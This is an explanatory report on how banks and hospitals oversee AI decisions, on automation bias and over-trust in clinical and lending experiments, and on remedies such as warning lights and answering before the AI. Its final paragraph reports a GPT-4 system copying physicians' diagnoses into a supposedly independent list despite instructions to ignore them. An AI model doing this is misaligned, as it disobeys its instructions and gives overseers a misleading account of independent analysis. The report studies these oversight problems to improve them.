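# AI decisions in finance and medicine with little human control: harms, over-trust and the response of regulators

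## What counts as deploying AI without adequate human control?

Banks, insurers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which claims to pay and which patients need a doctor now. Much of this software is familiar, such as credit scores, fraud filters and risk scores calculated from patients' records. Newer systems include large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as payments or orders, towards a goal. Institutions commonly say that a person remains in charge of these systems. Human control is adequate when that person could recognise a wrong output and has a real chance to stop or undo it before it does lasting damage. This depends on how the institution arranges the work.

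### Four arrangements

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An automated decision takes effect without a person approving the individual case. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. It has a human on the loop if the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, so its decisions are automated but supervised.

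Suppose a woman asks her bank for a £10,000 loan. Under decision support, an underwriter sees the software's score and its recommendation to decline, reads her payslips and makes his own decision. With a human in the loop, the software writes the refusal, but the bank doesn't send it until the underwriter approves it. With a human on the loop, the software sends the refusal immediately, while a manager monitors approval rates, defaults and complaints and can pause the system or reverse a decision. Without that manager, the bank would be making automated decisions that nobody monitors.

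A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can operate with different levels of human control. Under decision support, the software shows a warning beside the patient's name, and a nurse or doctor examines the patient and decides what to do. With a human in the loop, the software drafts an order for blood tests and antibiotics, which a doctor must sign before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the software summons the emergency team itself, while a senior nurse monitors the ward's alerts and can call the team off. Under full automation without a monitor, the software would send the order without anyone's approval.

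In the hospital case, a doctor can accept or reject the software's warnings, but receives no warning if the software gives a septic patient a low score. The software has then in effect made an automated decision about that patient, whatever the hospital calls the arrangement.

### The autonomy spectrum

*The Mills Review* (2026) sets out a finer scale of five levels, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). Sheldon Mills published the review in July, after the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, asked him to study how AI could change retail finance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

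Each name describes the human, not the AI, so a "consultant" here is a person whom the AI consults.

| Role of the human | What happens | Example for a customer | Example inside a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | AI summarises the terms of a product | AI summarises a customer's identity-check file |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings accounts as the customer refines the search | Investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together |
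| Consultant | AI leads and recommends; the human gives guidance | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | AI recommends small-business lending decisions; underwriters guide the edge cases |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions; the human authorises key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing |
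| Observer | AI acts continuously within limits; the human monitors | AI moves money and logs what it did | AI pursues investigations and changes its detection methods; staff watch for drift |

Decision support covers roughly the first three rows. The approver row resembles a human in the loop, but the human signs off only on key steps, not every output. Feng and colleagues describe an agent at this level that turns to its user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs an approval, under conditions the user may have set beforehand. A bank could say with some truth that a person approves what its agent does, even though the agent takes most of its actions without approval. At the observer level, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

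Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. He also uses the loan example to distinguish autonomy from automation. If a lender puts a newer AI model into a loan assessment that was already automatic, no person's role changes, so the lender barely moves along the spectrum. This is a fair way to track change inside firms but a poor way to measure control, because nobody looks at the applicant's case under either system.

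### How far adoption has gone

By their own account, most financial firms sit towards the cautious end. The latest official UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey differed between rounds. A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents:

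- 80% use agents for decision support;
- 46% have agents that execute actions within predefined rules;
- 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions;
- 2% have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

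The 2% counts only agents, so it is not the share of firms that let software make decisions. Firms were using older kinds of model to make decisions long before anyone called them agents. *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), a summary of the 2024 round by the trade association techUK, reported that 55% of AI uses involved automated decision-making.

Tech Monitor reported that 95% of insurers used AI in the 2024 survey. Mills cites a worldwide 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. These figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the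 rate of small ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

Figures for hospitals also vary. In 2023 about 65% of US hospitals used AI or predictive models within their electronic health records, according to a *Health Affairs* study reported by MedTech Dive, and the same hospital survey found 71% in 2024. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their record systems in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The 2026 figures come from industry surveys, which disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) gives 75% of 120 US health systems, up from 59% in 2025, counting even a single application as use. Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026) gives 93%.

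More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI at work, double the share in 2023. Most of this use is for paperwork and summaries, where a mistake may do little harm. But in November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* on a newer survey in which many physicians also used AI to make clinical decisions, even though they worried about its accuracy.

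### How a person in charge loses control

A hospital or bank can have a person sign off on every AI decision and still lose control of those decisions, most simply by giving the reviewer too many cases. A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the system is right 98% of the time, eight of those cases are wrong, and nothing shows the reviewer which ones. Such conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it.

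A reviewer can lack time even when there are few cases. A doctor with one alert and a full waiting room can click yes or no but may be unable to go and look at the patient. Similarly, a trader whose price expires in five seconds can accept or reject a trade but may not have time to check it.

Other reviewers have enough time but lack the information to check the output. An underwriter who sees only the word "decline" and a score of 540 cannot tell whether the model misread a payslip. To judge the output, he needs the inputs that drove the score, the model's record on similar applicants, or a fact about this applicant that the model didn't have. LLMs make checking harder. Mills points out that their outputs can be plausible without being correct, and that firms may be unable to show how a model arrived at a result.

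An employer can also suppress disagreement with the model without forbidding it. If a claims reviewer must write a page of justification for each override and nothing for each approval, or if her manager scores her on how often she matches the model, agreement becomes the safe choice, even when she knows the output is wrong.

All four failures are hard to detect from outside, because a careful approval and a reflexive one leave the same name and time stamp in the record. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem of the approver role. Mills holds that a firm that says a person remains in the loop must also specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how the firm records a challenge and where a disputed case goes.

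### Why errors matter more here

In many uses of AI, a wrong output wastes a few minutes, but in finance and medicine the harm can be impossible to undo. By the time a bank reverses a mistaken refusal, the applicant may have lost the house to another buyer, and a hospital cannot undo a six-hour delay in giving antibiotics. Mills ties the amount of control to this difference, recommending automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and more human approval for high-value ones.

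One model also repeats its mistakes. An underwriter who misjudges self-employed people harms only the applicants whose files she handles, but a model that wrongly refuses 1% of 500,000 applicants harms 5,000, and they may well be the same sort of people each time. If rival lenders buy the same model, applicants will face the same error at each of them. DIGIT reported that outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms class as highly material. However, once somebody finds the flaw, one correction can fix it everywhere, which no bank can do with 200 underwriters.

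The people affected by a faulty AI decision are badly placed to find the fault. A refused borrower can't see that similar applicants got loans, and a patient has no sign that a system failed to raise an alert. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, nearly half were unsure whether AI had already played a part in their healthcare, and 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses it (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*).

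### A working test of haste

In this report, a deployment is hasty if the institution lets the system affect real people before it can answer yes to each of the five questions below and show why. That judgment should not depend on how the deployment turned out. The questions are this report's own working test and do not come from any statute or regulator's rulebook.

1. Has someone validated the system on the population it serves? A sepsis model that works in a city teaching hospital may fail in a rural one with older patients and different record-keeping. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes this kind of local evaluation as essential. Yet of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, only 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, in the study that MedTech Dive covered. In 2026 fewer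 than half of health systems had a dedicated data environment for testing AI, according to Pennic.

2. Does the institution know the error rate? It needs two numbers, the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses, because overall accuracy can conceal either. If two patients in a hundred have sepsis, software that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate.

3. Does the reviewer have the time and authority to refuse? A log of overrides helps here. Thousands of approvals without one refusal could mean a superb model, but more likely nobody is checking. Where no one reviews single cases, the question applies to whoever can halt the system.

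4. Does anyone monitor the results after launch? Customers, patients and fraud patterns change, and a model that passed its tests can get worse without anyone touching it. In the UK survey 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, as DIGIT noted.

5. Can the affected person appeal, to someone able to change the outcome? This requires that the person know a decision took place, which the Pew figures make doubtful for many patients.

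How much each question matters depends on the setting. An appeal can help a borrower who was refused a loan, so a somewhat higher error rate can be acceptable if the lender's appeals process is quick and honest. An appeal does nothing for a patient with sepsis, so a hospital has to validate the alert and get its miss rate right before switching it on. Failing the test does not prove harm. An unvalidated alert may save lives, but the hospital using it has no good way of knowing whether it does.

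## How does over-trust in AI advice produce errors?

Doctors may accept wrong answers from an AI system even when their hospital has validated the software and given them the time and authority to refuse its advice. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy on the particular case warrants. A doctor who usually follows a system that is right 95% of the time is behaving sensibly, but she over-trusts it if she accepts its output when something about the patient should have made her doubt it. A mistake that follows bad AI advice is therefore not always a sign of over-trust, and the experiments don't always distinguish over-trust from reasonable reliance.

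### Why people stop checking

Research on automation bias began in aviation, long before doctors used chatbots. Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the experiments into a single account based on limited attention. In their review, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. For example, a pilot flying by hand through bad weather while a system monitors the engines will focus on the flying, because the engines seem to need no attention. A radiologist with forty scans waiting and a phone ringing is in much the same position.

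Checking AI advice also takes work. To verify a program's count of the tumour cells on a slide, a pathologist would have to count them herself, so the program would save her no work. Accepting the count is quicker and, if the program is good, nearly always harmless. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to check, even though an independent check is most valuable for those outputs.

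The confident style of AI output may also lead people to trust wrong answers. An LLM writes a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of studies of doctors working with AI, treats this explanation as plausible but untested. Confidence scores might mislead in the same way. In a radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave a confidence of 99.3% for a wrong reading of one patient's X-rays.

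Employers can add to the pressure to follow AI. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a controlled experiment from the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow even poor AI advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey found the same tendencies toward over-trust in experts and novices, and simple practice or training did not remove them.

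Over-trust produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when an underwriter declines a sound applicant because the model scored her too low. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clinician overlooks sepsis in a patient whose low score triggered no warning. Researchers have mostly studied commission errors, which are easier to set up in experiments, although Sánchez's review includes evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

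### Experiments with planted errors

In the best-known demonstration in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating suggested by what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

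Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists. It fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among the very experienced, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine.

These large drops probably overstate the effect. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the same radiologists would have scored those 12 images without one. If the images were hard, they would have got some wrong anyway. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

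In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who understand LLMs handle their advice well. The study took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, and about 70% did. One group of 22 got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

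Three physicians who didn't know which group was which then marked the reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both averages include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound, so if the flawed cases account for the whole gap, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

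Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the physicians' lower scores show the ordinary effect of false information. On that view, physicians would also have scored worse with a misprinted textbook or a confidently mistaken colleague, so a special bias towards machines isn't needed to explain the result.

The objection seems right about causes. Qazi and colleagues compared good and bad advice from ChatGPT, but no group received the same bad advice from a person, and none worked without advice. Some evidence from finance suggests that the source matters. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of them strictly worse. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut good choices by almost 30 points, while human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less effect. But the chatbot's arguments may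 simply have been better. A clean test would show physicians the same wrong diagnosis and vary only whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

There is another reason not to judge the physicians in Pakistan harshly. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 working alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Ignoring the model lowered those physicians' scores far more than following it could have. A physician in Pakistan who had seen such results would have had decent grounds for deferring to the AI, and with only six cases and no feedback, they had little chance to notice that the advice they received was unreliable.

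The objection matters less in practice, because a hospital that has a physician review AI output relies on her to catch what is false, whatever psychologists call her failure to do so. These physicians had training and reference books and were free to ignore the chatbot, yet they still missed a good deal of false output. Their checking was weak, even if a human colleague would have misled them just as badly.

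These experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often current AI models give it. The researchers planted the errors and chose to make half the cases wrong, so that share is not ChatGPT's error rate. The harm from commission errors depends on the product of three rates: how often the AI is wrong, how often the person would have been right without it, and how often that person then switches to the wrong answer. Better models lower the first rate but might well raise the third, because someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one.

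### What happens with a real, fallible AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested pathology experts using a working AI system that made real errors. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first made their estimates alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with the AI's estimate in view. The AI did very well on roughly half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because those images came from datasets unlike its training data. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

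Overall, the experts' estimates improved with the AI. But in about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. With 28 people and 20 images, that is around 40 reversals. Some of these were probably chance, since the same person may well estimate 27% one week and 23% a fortnight later without AI. An earlier review of other medical specialties had found rates from 6% to 11%.

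The experts assessed half the images under a time limit. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it pushed the wrong estimates further from the truth. The experts also relied on the AI more when time was short.

Across all the images, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, although 50% would generally be rational if the adviser is independent and well-meaning. But moving halfway is far too much on an image where the AI is badly wrong. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. However, those who were more confident in their AI-aided answers had relied on it more. A manager might therefore take a reviewer's confidence as evidence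 of careful checking when it could be a sign of greater reliance on the AI.

Rainey and colleagues used a much weaker system. It had performed well in the laboratory, but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 sets of patients' X-rays. The 94 participants were 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Even this poor system raised overall accuracy from 52.2% to 60.6%. Initial accuracy was low partly because participants used their own devices, often phones, so the direction of these changes deserves more weight than their size.

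There is less evidence from ordinary clinical work, but so far it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. To check whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The classifier did little better than guessing. There was also no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about the rare case in which the chatbot is wrong and the physician is tired, because a handful of such cases would barely affect a comparison of all the notes.

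### One system that corrects and misleads

Most of these experiments produce a single score that combines the good and bad effects of AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to separate them.

CORA is an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. The version that physicians saw used Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a hospital could run on its own computers, to generate the answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 decisions. For each question, physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

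Accuracy went from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 answers that had been wrong and overturned 23 that had been right, and everything else stayed as it was. So the gain is

(110 − 23) ÷ 736 = 11.8 percentage points,

or 14.9 points of correction minus 3.1 points of damage. Anyone who looks only at the average sees a useful tool and misses the 23.

To judge the physicians' reliance on CORA, it helps to sort the decisions by who was right at the start.

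| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions in the top row, so the rate of adopting correct advice was 64.3%. They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions in the next row, so the rate of resisting wrong advice was 64.6%. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Physicians overturned 23 of their own correct answers, but only 17 of those changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so second thoughts or misclicks are more likely explanations.

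The two rates are almost identical, yet the physicians gained a great deal because CORA was right in 171 of the disagreements and wrong in only 48. If those two numbers had been swapped and the physicians had behaved in exactly the same way, they would have lost about 30 answers, or 4 points. The same habits of trust can therefore help with one system and do harm with another, and a physician may have little idea which kind of system she is using.

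The table also shows that physicians erred more often by trusting too little. They wrongly rejected good advice 61 times and wrongly accepted bad advice 17 times. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so always following it would have beaten the physicians' actual accuracy of 82.6%. Perfect judgment about when to follow it would have raised their accuracy to 94.0%. So Chanda and colleagues don't describe the overall pattern as classic automation bias, in which people would adopt nearly all advice, good or bad.

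Physicians were less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did. They also adopted CORA's correct advice more often when a citation seemed supportive (76.9%) than when none did (34.0%).

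A citation can seem to support a wrong answer when the cited passage discusses the right disease and the right drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. A physician who reads such a passage may feel that she has now checked the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think this is what happened. Relying on apparent support lets through errors that look well sourced, but it works well on average. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

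Twenty-three decisions is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without, though they don't overlap. The bigger problem is that the researchers recorded how the physicians rated the citations but did not vary the citations. A physician whom CORA had already partly persuaded might have rated its sources generously, which would make the rating a result of the persuasion rather than its cause. An experiment that randomly assigned good, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers would test this.

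The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without advice, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering. The bottom row of the table suggests that this effect was small. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions were presumably harder, and CORA's wrong answers may have misled the physicians, but if reflection alone had produced the improvement, physicians should have corrected a few of these answers.

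### Loan officers, bankers and credit analysts

The same mechanism should apply in finance. Underwriters also have limited attention, and checking a credit model's output takes them as much effort as checking a scan takes a radiologist. But experiments on finance professionals have had mixed results, and several found that participants trusted the software too little.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these studies, run in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose between two loan applicants 12 times and earned money according to how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid in an earlier experiment. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,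 and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both systems to about the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers call this reluctance to take a computer's advice "algorithm aversion". The generic AI still tilted choices against women and Italians. A slight influence on each decision is therefore enough for a biased model to change who gets credit, even when staff often ignore its advice.

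*Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites work by Carter and Hersh with another large bank, where most managers who saw an algorithm's insights about loan performance did not change their beliefs. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a human banker at a large European savings bank the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not make the advice worse, and that customers were more willing to follow it than advice from the AI alone.

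*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications, the closest equivalent in finance to Chanda's study. Human evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections. Evaluators made the decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

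Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make the evaluators override it much more often, but their overrides improved. They turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. They chose better which decisions to override because they could see when the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. I think this fits quite well with Chanda's result, although evidence on the screen sometimes misled physicians there, because in both studies people caught the errors that looked wrong. Physicians who found CORA's citations unconvincing resisted its wrong answers 92% of the time. Showing reasons helps a reviewer when the reasons for a bad output are visibly bad, but it doesn't help, or does harm, when they look fine.

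Lay people also followed wrong AI advice in a simpler lending task. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making (2022)*, participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time when they saw no explanation, and 70.9% of the time when the system also displayed the outcome it predicted. Listing the factors behind the recommendation made almost no difference, at 62.5%. Participants needed no lending expertise, so these rates are weak evidence of how often underwriters would follow wrong advice.

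Short experiments can also miss effects that develop over months of working with a model. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* reports six studies, each with three sessions, of people using a corporate credit-rating AI that was better at the task than they were. As they gained experience, their own first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. They may simply have been learning from a more accurate model. But if a bank employs a reviewer for her independent opinion, and her opinions drift towards the model's, including its errors, her review becomes less independent each year.

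None of these experiments tested working underwriters with planted LLM errors, so there is no financial counterpart to the 14-point loss in Pakistan. Finance professionals may be worse than doctors at learning when to doubt a system because they get so little feedback on whether it was right. A loan may take years to go bad. If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the underwriter who approved the refusal never finds out that the model was wrong.

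## Does human review catch AI errors, and what improves it?

Physicians stop most plainly dangerous AI advice, at least when they have time to look at it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses that the researchers had written but the physicians believed came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, one or both doses were far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

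The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, the decision a human on the loop has to make. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. The study's abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts physicians who wouldn't have stopped the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Including them seems generous, since physicians had wanted a senior opinion on 40% of the patients before they saw any AI advice.

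They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 cases, then out of 1,000 recommendations, physicians who behaved like these would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose need not hurt the patient, because the physician then chooses the dose herself. But a hospital that saw 35 needless stops for every useful one might well be tempted to make stopping harder.

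The 83% rate is probably close to the best a hospital could hope for. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that the system had never had a prospective trial. On a night shift, errors would be subtler and rarer, and a doctor would have less time to catch them.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the physicians, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe. But the physicians did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong. They probably recognised a bad dose because it was so far from the one they had just chosen.

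### Training and explanations

Training is the cheapest remedy, but it isn't enough by itself. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 20 hours of it and still did much worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group given the same advice, so it can't show how much worse the physicians would have done without training. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, the nurse argued for the AI's unsafe dose after one of each physician's decisions, and two junior physicians gave in. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the system's limits could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

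Explaining an AI's output does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a systematically biased AI. The bias lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not prevent this. Bokov and colleagues also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

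Loan evaluators made better decisions about when to override an algorithm once they saw its reasons, so explanations can improve human review. But an explanation can only help a reviewer who has the time and knowledge to check it.

### A warning light from other models

The most promising result for a remedy so far comes from a trial of a simple on-screen signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without the signal. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The signal first showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a sensible starting level of trust. Then, for each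 case, it showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for ChatGPT's recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases averaged about 15 points. Every participant had AI training, so this is also direct evidence that training leaves much room for improvement. The interval is wide, and the true effect could be quite small.

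The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely, because a general figure doesn't show a physician which of the six cases to doubt. But errors may have been easier to flag in the trial than they would be in practice, because the researchers inserted them by hand and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. In ordinary use, models trained on much the same medical text may well make the same mistakes, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. That could leave the physician more trusting than if she had seen no light. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a much harder test.

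### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found that physicians who did this were still willing to change their answers, despite the worry that people would defend their first answer whatever the AI advised. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, answered four questions about the patient's care, and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. At first, only 12% correctly chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. After the advice, average accuracy over the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who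 saw a Black woman.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in 2026, compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own answers with physicians who saw it afterwards. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases using a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing it. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

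Neither study planted errors in the AI's advice, so neither shows whether answering first protects people from bad advice, which is the main reason to do it. The evidence from studies that included wrong advice is mixed at best. In Chanda's study, dermatology physicians answered first and still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Answering first does reliably provide a record. A hospital that stores the physician's first answer can count how often she disagreed with the AI and check which of the two was right.

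Answering first has another drawback if the physician then types her answer into the AI. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the physician did. The model often copied the physician's answer despite instructions to ignore it.

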